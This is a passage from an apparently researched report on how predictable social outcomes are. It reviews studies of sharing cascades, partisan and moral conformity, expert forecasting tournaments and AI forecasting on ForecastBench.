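Other researchers have reported much more successful forecasts of sharing cascades. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) followed public photos uploaded to Facebook in June 2013, each for 28 days. Once a photo had five reshares, they predicted whether it would reach ten.

"Can Cascades Be Predicted?" tests whether a cascade will double in size because the answer is yes about half the time. Cascade sizes on Facebook roughly follow a power law, under which a photo with k reshares has about a k/x chance of eventually reaching x. The chance of doubling is therefore about 50% at any size, so guessing at random and always predicting that a photo won't double are each right about half the time.

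Their model was right for 79.5% of about 150,000 photos. Timing mattered most. Photos that gained their first reshares quickly were more likely to keep growing, and the model was right 78.0% of the time using timing alone, compared with 72.2% using everything except timing. Using only facts about the photo and its caption, it was right 55.8% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss.

Accuracy improved as cascades grew. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten. But each forecast covered only one doubling, and a photo that goes from five reshares to 5,000 has to double about ten times. A forecaster who is right about the first doubling may know little about the tenth. Among photos that eventually had at least 100 reshares, accuracy at telling the larger cascades from the smaller rose steadily with every reshare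 the researchers observed, so the first few did not settle the outcome.

Different people often upload the same photo to Facebook, which allows comparisons much like those between the Music Lab's parallel worlds. Cheng and colleagues found 983 photos with many separate uploads. A typical photo had one or a few large cascades and many small ones, and the Gini coefficient for cascade size among uploads of the same photo averaged 0.79. Yet when their model was given the start of the cascades from ten uploads of the same photo, it picked the eventual largest 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

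This is weaker evidence of path dependence than the Music Lab provides. The uploads came from different people and companies, some with far larger followings, so the cascades started under different conditions. They also competed for some of the same viewers. When a photo had at least ten uploads, its largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the earliest fifth of them as from the latest fifth. But the result shows that an item's success can vary greatly between attempts yet still be fairly predictable once each attempt is under way.

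### An earthquake model for tweets

Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, forecast the final number of retweets instead of a single doubling. They adapted a type of model first used for earthquakes, in which each shock raises the chance of further shocks. Similarly, each retweet exposes new followers who may retweet in turn. The basic formula is:

expected final retweets = R + p(N − Nₑ) / (1 − pn)

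R is the number of retweets so far. N is the total number of followers of everyone who has posted the tweet, and Nₑ is roughly the number who have already had time to react. The tweet's infectiousness, p, is the chance that a follower who sees it will retweet it, and n is the average number of followers per retweeter.

Suppose a tweet has 100 retweets and has reached the feeds of 50,000 followers, of whom 20,000 have had time to react. Its infectiousness is about 100/20,000, or 0.5%. At that rate, the other 30,000 followers should produce about 150 more retweets. If the average retweeter has 100 followers, each retweet leads to 0.5 more, each of those to another 0.5, and so on, so the 150 grow to 150/(1 − 0.5) = 300. The forecast is a total of 400 retweets.

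Such forecasts become unreliable as pn, the average number of further retweets each retweet leads to, approaches 1. At 0.9, the multiplier 1/(1 − pn) is 10. At 0.95 it is 20, so a small error in p can double the forecast of future retweets. At 1 or above, the expected total is infinite and the method gives no forecast. In practice, interest fades and the cascade eventually slows. Zhao and colleagues therefore re-estimated p continually, gave more weight to recent retweets, and scaled their forecasts down to allow for tweets getting stale.

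The test used tweets from October 2011 that eventually had at least 50 retweets. The median error in the forecast of the final count was 25% after ten minutes and 15% after an hour. The method was about 30% more accurate than the others tested, which included multiplying the current count by a fixed number. Ten minutes after posting, the 500 tweets with the highest forecasts included 78 of the 100 that ended up with the most retweets.

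However, some errors were much larger than the median. After an hour, the forecast was off by about 30% or more for a quarter of the tweets, and by 62% or more for one in twenty. About 1.3% of tweets were still growing too fast to forecast. One popular tweet, which mentioned Muammar Gaddafi's death and Justin Bieber, grew too fast to forecast for its first 70 minutes. Chevrolet's account retweeted it about half an hour after it appeared, which may have kept it spreading. An event like that could easily spoil a forecast made in the first few minutes.

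### Why both sets of results can be right

These are the main results side by side:

| Study | When the researchers made the forecast | Which cascades they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakshy and colleagues | Before the first retweet | Tweets with links | R² of about 0.34 |
| Martin and colleagues | Before the first retweet | Tweets with links to popular sites | R² of 0.42, or 0.48 on a subset |
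| Cheng and colleagues | After five reshares | Photos with at least five reshares | 79.5% right about doubling |
| Zhao and colleagues | After one hour | Tweets with at least 50 retweets | Median error of 15% |

The most important difference is what the forecasters knew. By the time a photo has five reshares, some of the luck in its cascade has already played out. The right person may have seen it, or it may have appeared at a bad time of day. An ex ante forecaster has to treat these events as chance, while an early-observation forecaster can see their effects in the speed of the first reshares. The first draws from the urn were informative for the same reason.

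Forecasters who observe a cascade's early growth also have less left to predict. According to Zhao and colleagues, tweets like those they studied receive about a quarter of their retweets in roughly the first five minutes, and three-quarters in the first six hours. If half of a tweet's retweets have arrived after an hour, a 15% error in the final count is a 30% error in the number still to come.

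Results also depend on which tweets a study includes. Zhao and colleagues considered only tweets that reached 50 retweets, so their method never had to separate these from the vast majority, which get fewer. Martin and colleagues' models had to forecast the cascade size of every tweet, and making that separation was most of the difficulty.

The two studies' results are closer than their scores make them look. If Cheng and colleagues' forecasts were well calibrated, being right 79.5% of the time on evenly balanced cases would imply an R² of at least 0.35, so "nearly 80% accurate" and "less than half of the variation" could describe the same forecast. That R² is not directly comparable with Martin and colleagues' 0.48, though, because it measures forecasts of doubling rather than final size. The studies largely agree that content alone predicts little. Cheng and colleagues' content-based forecasts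 were right 55.8% of the time, which could mean an R² of as little as 0.01, and Martin and colleagues' models had an R² below 0.05 when they used only facts about the content.

### Whether newer models have raised ex ante accuracy

Much recent work on cascades still predicts their size from their early spread. *AutoCas* (2025) uses large language models to predict a cascade's later size from the part that has already happened. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) uses models of the same general kind as TabPFN. Its inputs include the number of reposts so far, the average follower count of the people who reposted, and the time since the last repost. A forecaster could know a few of the inputs in advance, such as the original poster's follower count, but most exist only once the cascade has begun. Higher accuracy on these tasks would not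 show that forecasts made before a cascade begins had improved.

Some researchers try to predict popularity from several kinds of data at once, such as a post's images and text. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) compares such methods. They could in principle address the main weakness of the 2016 study, its crude measures of content, because current models can process the linked article and picture instead of relying on a subject category. It remains unclear whether this has raised the ex ante R² above the 0.48 of 2016, and a higher R² on another website, or on a sample with more hits, would not show that it had.

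A fair test would give a new model the same tweets that Martin and colleagues used, along with the full content of each link and the user's past success, but no information about early retweets. The researchers would also have to check that the model's training data did not reveal which links became popular, since the training data of a language model built after 2015 may cover the biggest hits. If R² rose well above 0.48, part of what looked like luck in 2016 was due to missing information about content. If it did not, the case for a low limit on predictability would be stronger.

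## Whether political and moral opinions also diverge between parallel worlds

People may hold political and moral opinions more firmly than opinions about songs. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) tested whether chance can shape these opinions too, by asking 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans about unfamiliar issues in separate worlds. The party that favoured a statement in one world often opposed it in another. But the study measured which party took which side, whereas a collective moral verdict depends on whether most people approve. Other experiments have found that social influence can shift moral judgments, though there is much less evidence that it can reverse a clear majority.

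### Twenty issues in ten worlds

Macy and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once as a survey with 2,271 people and once as a game with 2,310. Each time they recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from an online research panel and randomly assigned them to ten worlds of equal size. Each survey world therefore had about 227 people, roughly 114 from each party.

Participants said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements, in random order, on issues "that might become future controversies". Many were about policy, such as banning cryptocurrencies, licensing jurors, or letting robots act as lawyers. Others were about obedience, group loyalty and the character of students, which are closer to morality. The researchers tested the statements beforehand to avoid issues where people already had firm opinions or the parties disagreed, much as the Music Lab used unknown bands.

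In eight of the worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had been more likely to agree with it so far, red if Republicans had, and purple if the parties were tied. The colour did not show how large the difference was. Each answer updated the comparison for the next participant in the same world. In the other two worlds, the statements were always purple. The question asked for people's "own individual opinion" but began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", to remind them of their party.

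Suppose three of the first five Democrats agree with a statement and only two of the first five Republicans do. The next participant sees the statement in blue. A Republican without a firm opinion may take this as a reason to disagree, which widens the gap and makes the statement more likely to stay blue.

### How often the parties changed sides

Macy and colleagues measured partisan alignment, the share of Democrats who agreed with a statement minus the share of Republicans who did. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree, the alignment is 0.20. In the survey version's independent worlds, the average size of the gap, whichever party agreed more, was about 0.10 among people who identified strongly with their party and 0.08 among the rest. In the worlds with influence, it was 0.29 among strong identifiers and 0.21 among the rest.

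In these larger divisions, the party that supported a statement could differ from world to world. Most Democrats endorsed the statement on student character in one world and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the positions were reversed. Within a single world, however, the divisions can look like the product of ideology. In one world, most Republicans agreed and most Democrats disagreed with the statements about great books, obedience and petrol engines, and the reverse was true for robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. An observer who saw only that world might look for a principle that connects the six positions.

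On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. When Macy and colleagues compared the worlds two at a time, the party more likely to agree was different in 49% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. These two figures can't measure the same thing. The party more likely to agree on an issue can differ in at most 16 of the 28 pairs of worlds, which happens when the eight worlds split four against four. If only 13 issues had ever changed sides, the overall rate could not exceed 37%. Presumably the 13 are the issues with statistically significant reversals, and the 49% also includes cases where the parties barely differed.

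The size of the gaps is therefore more informative. An issue's alignment differed by 0.28 on average between two influence worlds. For the independent condition, Macy and colleagues compared random halves of the 463 participants, as in the Music Lab. They report an average difference of 0.006, which is too small to be the typical gap, because chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.07 with about 116 people from each party in each half. The figure may be a misprint, or positive and negative gaps may have cancelled out in the average. If the true figure is near 0.07, influence still made the gaps about four times as large.

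Influence also linked issues that had little to do with each other. Of the 190 possible pairs of issues, 129 had a statistically significant correlation in at least one influence world. In two of the worlds, for instance, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to believe that life will be better in 100 years, but in a third they were more likely to believe it. On average, the correlations in one world accounted for only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another. The correlations in one world's survey could be used to predict a second survey of the same world well, but would be almost useless for predicting the other worlds.

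### Predicting the sides

The alignment of the first ten participants on an issue predicted the alignment among everyone who came later fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was still 0.65 when Macy and colleagues left the first hundred participants out of the later group. Squaring a correlation gives the R² of the best straight-line forecast, so an early-observation forecast from ten people would have had an R² of about 0.45.

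A forecast made beforehand from uninfluenced opinion did worse. Macy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.18 between alignment in the independent and influence worlds, which implies an R² of only 0.03. Elsewhere in the article, they give 0.43 for what appears to be the same correlation. Since 0.43 squared is 0.18, the smaller number may be the R² itself. Early answers predicted better in either case, but by much less if R² was 0.18.

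The choice of issues also made the ex ante forecast harder. The researchers had selected statements on which the parties hardly differed, so uninfluenced opinion varied little from issue to issue, and much of the variation that remained was sampling error. The correlation would almost certainly have been higher if the statements had included abortion and gun control.

The game version weakened the effect of early answers. Participants competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement in a separate survey. Before predicting, they chose ideology, history or popularity as the best explanation for their party's position. They gave their own opinion last. Macy and colleagues expected the game to strengthen influence, but 38% of predictions in the influence worlds went against the answers of earlier participants. Many people then gave opinions that matched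 these predictions.

In this version, uninfluenced opinion correlated with the final alignment at 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the first ten participants. The parties still changed sides between worlds, but less predictably in the survey than in the game. The researchers suggest that asking for an explanation drew attention away from others' answers and towards the statement itself. If they are right, how predictable a new issue is may depend partly on how much people think about it before they choose a side.

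Outside the experiment, the first people to take a position are not a random sample. Macy and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller, who described how Republican voters came to support wage and price controls after President Nixon imposed them in 1971. A forecaster might predict prominent politicians' positions from their ideology, which would remove some of the luck. But that method would have failed in Nixon's case, because his decision was out of character for his party.

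### Why the sides did not drift back

Van de Rijt had argued that a false lead usually shrinks as more people choose. Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and found no sign of such a correction in either version.

The coloured font helps to explain why. It gives the same signal until the lead changes, whereas with exact counts, each person who goes against the majority slightly weakens the signal for the next. In the survey version, about 62% of answers in the influence worlds matched the participant's party. If 62% of Democrats agree with a blue statement and 62% of Republicans disagree, the alignment will settle near 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, and the statement will stay blue. Only an unlikely run of people going against their parties could change the colour, and the more people had already answered, the longer that run would have to be.

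Macy and colleagues defend this design by arguing that people usually know which party supports a policy but not by what percentage. That seems reasonable for most political news. Still, they deliberately created the conditions for lasting divisions, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues later drew on the experiment for many of their examples of lock-in. The experiment shows that partisan sides can last when people respond only to which party is ahead, but it doesn't show how common this is. The worlds were also small, and the researchers acknowledge that the worlds might have converged if the experiment had continued.

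### Partisan sides and total approval

A complete reversal of the parties' positions need not change the population's verdict at all. Let D be the share of Democrats who agree and R the share of Republicans. When the parties are equal in size, as in the experiment:

alignment = D − R

total support = (D + R) / 2

These invented worlds show that the two measures can vary separately:

| World | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Alignment | Total support |
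|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 35% | 0.30 | 50% |
| B | 35% | 65% | −0.30 | 50% |
| C | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 65% |

The parties swap sides between worlds A and B, but total support is the same. They take the same sides in A and C, but only C has a majority in favour.

Macy and colleagues don't report total support in their article, although it could be calculated from the individual answers. They do report that, between two worlds, the majority position changed within one party 40% of the time and within both parties 20% of the time. These rates don't show how much total support changed. It may hardly change if Democrats switch from agreeing to disagreeing while Republicans do the reverse, but if both parties switch in the same direction, the overall majority reverses.

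Total support probably varied much less than alignment, because a blue statement encourages Democrats to agree and Republicans to disagree, and the two effects tend to cancel out. Suppose half of each party would agree without influence, and the colour shifts Democrats by 10 points and Republicans by 15. In a blue world, 60% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans agree, so total support is 47.5%. In a red world, the shares are 40% and 65%, so total support is 52.5%. Alignment differs by 50 points between the two worlds, but total support differs by only five.

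The cancellation is less complete when one party is larger. If Democrats made up 60% of the population, total support would be 53% in world A and 47% in world B. Whether a practice becomes legal could also depend on which party supports it and which is in power. The results of Macy and colleagues therefore matter for forecasting partisan conflict or legislation, but they are weak evidence about whether most people would approve of a practice.

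To measure how far approval itself can diverge, an experiment would have to show participants what most earlier people in their world thought, regardless of party. Van de Rijt did something similar with two environmental proposals, and the less popular one lost its false lead. Three experiments summarised in the National Science Foundation's public repository showed people charts of invented poll results on policy proposals, either for all US adults or for each party. Participants' support moved towards the opinions in the charts, so people respond to levels of support as well as to party affiliation. But these experiments had no feedback, because one person's answer did not change the chart shown to the next.

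### Issues on which people already lean

Macy and colleagues accept that religious, cultural and ideological commitments shape opinion on established controversies such as reproductive rights. Even on the unfamiliar issues they studied, the opinions people held without social influence made the result more likely to go one way. They conclude that divisions become unpredictable when social influence is stronger than a position's intrinsic appeal, which is roughly what this report calls quality.

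Social influence may matter less on new moral questions than their novelty suggests, because an unfamiliar practice can still involve familiar principles. Someone who has never heard of a particular embryo treatment may already have firm beliefs about embryos. Macy and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they looked for statements that didn't evoke existing opinions or party leanings. None of the statements they pretested was entirely free of them.

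Their participants also faced less pressure than people usually do. They did not talk to one another, hear from campaigners or read news about the issues, and many people think they ought to answer a survey independently. Macy and colleagues believe influence would have been much stronger in a chat room. But public debate gives people reasons and evidence, which might bring their opinions closer to what they would have thought without influence.

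### Later experiments with many worlds

Some later parallel-worlds experiments, such as Epstein and colleagues' study of hybrid animals, have returned to matters of taste. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, including Macy, replaced the people with language models.

The researchers tested 13 models and built 17 worlds for each. In one world, the simulated people chose songs independently. Eight worlds had recommendation counts beside songs in random order, and the other eight had the most recommended songs at the top. Each simulated person had an invented background and favourite kinds of music. Each chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

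The simulated worlds generally diverged more than the human ones had. Unpredictability was more than twice the human level among models that do not reason step by step before answering. Reasoning models were only modestly above the human level on average, and three were slightly below it when the list was sorted by popularity. The comparison is rough, because people in the Music Lab listened to different songs and chose which to download. But researchers who used such models to simulate public opinion might conclude that opinion depends more on early accidents than it does.

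Hashemi and colleagues also mention that later analyses of some human influence experiments found a tendency towards self-correction, as van de Rijt did for the Music Lab. The divisions in the 2019 experiment might therefore not have lasted, especially if people had seen how large they were.

### One extra vote

*Social influence bias*, by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, describes an experiment that measured approval directly on a real news-sharing site. The researchers randomly gave comments a single positive or negative vote and compared them with comments they had left alone. The study involved 101,281 comments over five months, according to Lab Online's *Following the herd* (2013).

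A false positive vote made later users 32% more likely to rate the comment positively. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the false vote raised final scores by 25% and made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of at least 10. False negative votes had no lasting effect because, although some users added negative votes of their own, more users responded with positive ones.

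At least part of the false votes' effect came from changing opinions rather than attracting different voters. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) explains that the researchers could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. The false votes increased voting, but he and his colleagues found little evidence that they attracted users who tended to vote more positively. Instead, the same groups of users gave a higher proportion of positive votes.

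The effect persisted, which is important evidence that an early accident can change approval outside a laboratory. But the effect was small, since the average score on the site was 1.9 and a 25% increase is only about half a vote. The experiment did not test whether one vote could turn a comment that most users disliked into one that most liked. Clicking on a comment is also not much like making a moral commitment, because most users presumably had no reason to care whether their ratings were consistent.

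### Moral judgments in front of a group

Psychologists have tested moral judgments more directly by adapting Asch's line-judging experiments. In *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), 103 Polish students first privately judged people in 20 short stories as mainly good or mainly bad. In one story, a woman gets a job only because her father is a friend of the boss. About two weeks later, each student judged the same people aloud after three actors had all given the opposite of the student's earlier answer. The students changed their answers 43% of the time.

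A second study put 138 British students in virtual reality with three computer-generated figures. Students changed their answers 30% of the time when they believed other people controlled the figures, and 26% when they believed AI did. This difference was not statistically significant.

Some of these changes would have happened without any pressure. There was no control group, and the researchers had chosen behaviour that people find only moderately wrong. Bocian and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between moral judgments made about a week apart. For a question with two answers, each chosen by half of people, this would mean that 15 to 20% of answers change without pressure. If that range applied here, it would account for over half of the changes in virtual reality and up to nearly half of those in front of real people.

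Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, did use a control group. They randomly assigned 120 adults to answer moral dilemmas on a video call either without other participants or after four actors who all gave the same answer. These are the shares of participants who gave the actors' answer in the eight main dilemmas:

| Is it acceptable to... | Actors' answer | Without actors | After the actors |
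|---|---|---|---|
| stop a tyrant from eating a dish that would kill him? | Yes | 60% | 68% |
| kill a dying sailor so that the crew has enough oxygen? | No | 32% | 43% |
| stop a colleague from taking a coma patient's organs for five others? | No | 30% | 40% |
| stop a police partner from torturing a suspected thief? | No | 23% | 37% |
| break the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing? | No | 22% | 38% |
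| interrupt a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two others nausea? | Yes | 5% | 23% |
| let a daughter be sexually exploited to feed the family? | Yes | 0% | 17% |
| kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others? | Yes | 0% | 15% |

Only the last four differences were statistically significant, but all eight were toward the actors' answer and averaged about 14 percentage points. Some people publicly accepted killing a healthy patient, which nobody in the control group did. But in the seven dilemmas where the actors opposed the control group's majority, most participants still gave the majority's answer.

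Other results are mixed. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues cite several studies in which written reports of other people's opinions changed moral judgments, but also one in which participants conformed when everyone answered aloud and not when they read the others' answers on a screen and replied by computer. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, recent research suggests that people are less willing to abandon moral norms than other norms. In Bocian and colleagues' first study, students conformed less on stories about harm than on those about fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, though not significantly less than on stories about bad manners. This pattern was much weaker in virtual reality.

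These results don't show that people changed their minds. Asch found that many participants agreed with the group in public while privately disagreeing, and the people on the video call may have done the same. Such conformity would affect customs more than answers to an anonymous survey, because customs depend on what people are willing to say and do in front of others.

The size of the shift gives a rough idea of when influence could sustain a different majority. If a unanimous group moves opinion by 14 points, a majority view can keep its majority only if at least 36% of people would hold it without influence. Seven of the actors' eight answers had less support than that in the control group. But the pressure came from four strangers on one occasion. If years among friends and neighbours moved opinion by 30 points, a view that only 20% would hold on their own could keep its majority.

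## How well experts, statistical models and AI systems forecast changes in society

Forecasting public opinion is easier in one respect than forecasting a child's grades, because individual surprises can cancel out in a total. They cancel only if they are independent, though, and a very weak link between people's opinions is enough to keep the total uncertain. In the largest test of expert forecasts of this kind, social scientists predicted twelve American trends over a year no better, on average, than members of the public. AI systems have improved quickly and now roughly match the best human forecasters, but mostly on questions whose answers are known within months.

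### Why a large population can still be unpredictable

Suppose 10,000 people will each approve of a practice with probability 0.6, independently. Any one person's answer is hard to predict, but the share who approve will fall between 59% and 61% about 19 times in 20, because its standard deviation (its typical distance from 60%) is about half a percentage point.

If people's opinions are correlated, the variance of that share is:

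Var(share) = p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Here p is each person's chance of approving, n is the number of people, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's answers. Each person adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number who approve, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρp(1 − p). Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the share who approve. As n grows, the part from individuals shrinks towards zero, but the part from pairs approaches ρp(1 − p) because the number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to n².

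With a correlation of 0.04, the variance is about 0.24 × 0.04 = 0.0096, so the standard deviation is about 10 points. Adding more people hardly changes it:

| Number of people | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if correlated at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 10.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 9.8 points |

Overall approval among 10,000 people whose opinions are correlated at 0.04 is as hard to predict as approval among 25 people with independent opinions. If the possible totals follow a bell curve, approval will fall below half about 15% of the time, whereas this would practically never happen if the 10,000 opinions were independent.

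A correlation of 0.04 between people's answers is very small. It could arise from a single shared event, such as a scandal, that is equally likely to leave everyone with a 50% or a 70% chance of approving. Two people chosen at random would then give the same answer 54% of the time, instead of the 52% expected if their answers were independent. A forecaster who knew whether the event would lead to 50% or 70% could predict the approval rate to within about half a percentage point.

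A single survey can't measure this correlation, because by the time interviewers ask their questions, the scandal has either happened or not, and people's answers vary independently around the figure for that outcome. To estimate ρ, researchers need several histories, as in a parallel-worlds experiment, or a long record of similar cases. In the Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour, any two draws have a correlation of 1/3, which is why the final share of red can settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

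Influence within small groups does much less harm to a forecast. Suppose the 10,000 people belong to 1,000 circles of ten friends, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each circle and none between circles. The standard deviation of the total is only 1.1 points, because unexpected results in different circles tend to cancel out. The total is harder to predict when one circle influences the next, or when everyone responds to the same news, party leaders or published polls.

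### Changes that come from births and deaths

Opinion can also change predictably as older people die and younger people come of age, even if nobody changes their mind. Sociologists call this cohort replacement.

In a hypothetical country, adults are spread evenly over the ages from 20 to 79. A practice is approved of by 70% of those under 50 and 40% of the rest, so overall approval is 55%. Each year the oldest one-sixtieth of adults die and the same number of people turn 20. If the newcomers resemble the youngest adults, approval rises by half a percentage point a year (30 points divided by 60), reaching 60% in ten years and 70% in thirty. A forecaster needs only a survey broken down by age to work this out.

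The forecast assumes that people keep their opinions as they age and that the next generation resembles the last one. Either assumption can fail. In India, for example, disapproval of divorce rose by 12 points between 2013 and 2025, so a forecaster who expected each generation to be more permissive than the one before would have wrongly predicted a fall.

Replacement is also slow. In the invented country, it could never move opinion by more than 1.7 points a year, even if everyone who died had disapproved and everyone who came of age approved. Gallup's figure for gay or lesbian relations fell seven points between 2022 and 2023, which is much too fast for replacement, so the fall must reflect changed minds, sampling error or both. Cohort replacement is most useful for forecasting opinion on an established issue on which generations differ and people rarely change their minds. There are no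 recorded differences between generations to extrapolate for a practice that no one has heard of.

### Social scientists and twelve American trends

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues invited social scientists to forecast how American society would change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments. In the first, 86 teams made forecasts for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams, some of which had entered the first, made forecasts for the last six of those months.

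Teams could choose from twelve monthly series. Three used the words people wrote on Twitter to measure life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion. Three more measured support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and political polarisation. The other six measured bias against Black Americans, bias against Asian Americans, and stereotypes about gender and careers, each in an explicit and an implicit form. The data for these six came from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of their attitudes.

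Every team received the same history for its chosen series, starting in January 2017 and covering 39 months in the first tournament and 45 in the second. For comparison, 802 members of the American public saw the same data and made forecasts for the first tournament. The organisers publicly registered the scientists' forecasts before the outcomes were known, so the scientists could not have used the outcomes to make them.

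The score was the average size of a forecast's errors divided by the average size of the errors from predicting that each past month would match the month before. If a series had moved by an average of two points a month and a forecast was off by an average of six, the forecast scored 3. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means the forecast was about as accurate as repeating the previous month had been in the past. In the first tournament, average scores ranged from about 1 for the easiest series to nearly 6 for the hardest.

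Those numbers understate the scientists' accuracy, because the comparison with the past uses the calmer years before the pandemic. A fairer test applies simple methods to the same months the scientists forecast. The Forecasting Collaborative used three: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from recent values and adds changes of the kind seen in the past), and a straight line fitted to the earlier data.

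In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the twelve series, explicit gender stereotypes. In the second, they did so on five, all measures of racial or gender bias. At least one of the simple methods roughly matched or beat the scientists on eleven series in the first tournament and eight in the second. Even against the top five forecasts for each series, a straight line was more accurate about half the time.

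Beating all three methods is a demanding standard, since nobody knows in advance which of them will do best. The scientists beat the average of the three methods on three series in the first tournament and seven in the second. In the second tournament, the simple methods' errors were about 1.4 times as large as the scientists', which the Forecasting Collaborative calls a small difference. Still, it suggests that expertise helped somewhat once the pandemic was under way.

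Overall, there was no significant difference in accuracy between the scientists and members of the public with no training in the subject. The scientists were more accurate on life satisfaction, polarisation and both measures of gender stereotypes, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. They did no better than the public on the other eight series.

### Why the experts did so poorly

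The teams that used the historical data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and only the forecasts that used data were significantly better than the public's. Roughly half of the forecasts in the first tournament were based on theory or intuition alone. Simpler statistical models were more accurate than complex ones. Teams did slightly better if a member had published research on the topic or had entered forecasting tournaments before, but their confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

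In the first tournament, forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the last six, with average scores of 3.16 and 2.59 (higher is worse), so distance in time did not cause most of the error. Many teams had started from the most recent figures and expected little to change. The pandemic then pushed several trends away from their usual levels, and they began to return later in the year, so a forecast of no change was worst for the months just ahead.

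Teams forecast more accurately when they had newer data. For November 2020 to April 2021, teams that entered both tournaments scored 2.54 with the forecasts they made at the start of the pandemic and 1.99 with those they made in the autumn (lower is better). Feedback on earlier errors probably doesn't explain the improvement, because teams that joined in the autumn, with the same six extra months of data but no earlier forecasts, were just as accurate as teams that revised old ones.

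Poor measurement does not explain which trends were hard to forecast. Data on support for the parties came from reputable national polls, yet this was among the hardest trends to forecast, while bias against Asian Americans and gender stereotypes were among the easier ones, although those data came from volunteers. Series that had varied more in the past tended to have larger errors, though the relation was modest. Forecasts of bias against Black Americans were among the worst in the first tournament, which began in the month that George Floyd was killed, and improved greatly in the second. The Forecasting Collaborative suggests a connection but calls it speculative. If it is right, the killing is an example of an event that affects many people at once, and such events keep a total uncertain however many people it includes.

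Several of the Forecasting Collaborative's explanations concern reducible error. Social scientists often study small effects under laboratory conditions, theorise about individuals instead of whole societies, and receive little training in forecasting. The group also considers that social change may be partly random, in which case no theory would beat a simple statistical model by much. One year of data from a pandemic is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The same experts might have done better in an ordinary year, although the straight-line forecast presumably would have too. The tournaments also did not test whether social theory helps predict changes over decades, for which three years of monthly figures might be a much poorer guide.

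### AI systems on ForecastBench

Most tests of AI forecasting use separate events rather than continuous trends. The main public comparison of AI and human forecasts is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems give probabilities for yes-or-no questions that nobody can yet answer, so the correct answers cannot be in their training data or on websites they search.

The questions are of two types. A program generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Each asks whether a figure will rise above some level by some date. "Market" questions come from sites where people bet on or forecast events, and often concern one-off developments in politics or technology.

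The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and perfect foresight gives 0. The Brier score can be converted to R², but the result depends on how often the events happen. A score of 0.081 corresponds to an R² of 0.68 if half of the events happen and 0.49 if a fifth do.

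The human forecasters used for comparison are superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 study which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

*ForecastBench* (2024) found that the best language models were less accurate than superforecasters when the benchmark began. They were still behind in October 2025, when the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the field built around 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A straight-line projection suggested that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

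In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

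A "statistically indistinguishable" result is compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a small lead for the superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a result at least this unfavourable to it would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so a human lead over them is quite plausible.

A larger problem is that superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would have done on questions they never saw, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects more forcefully that improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts that haven't been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the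 comparison, but its objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

### Copying the market price

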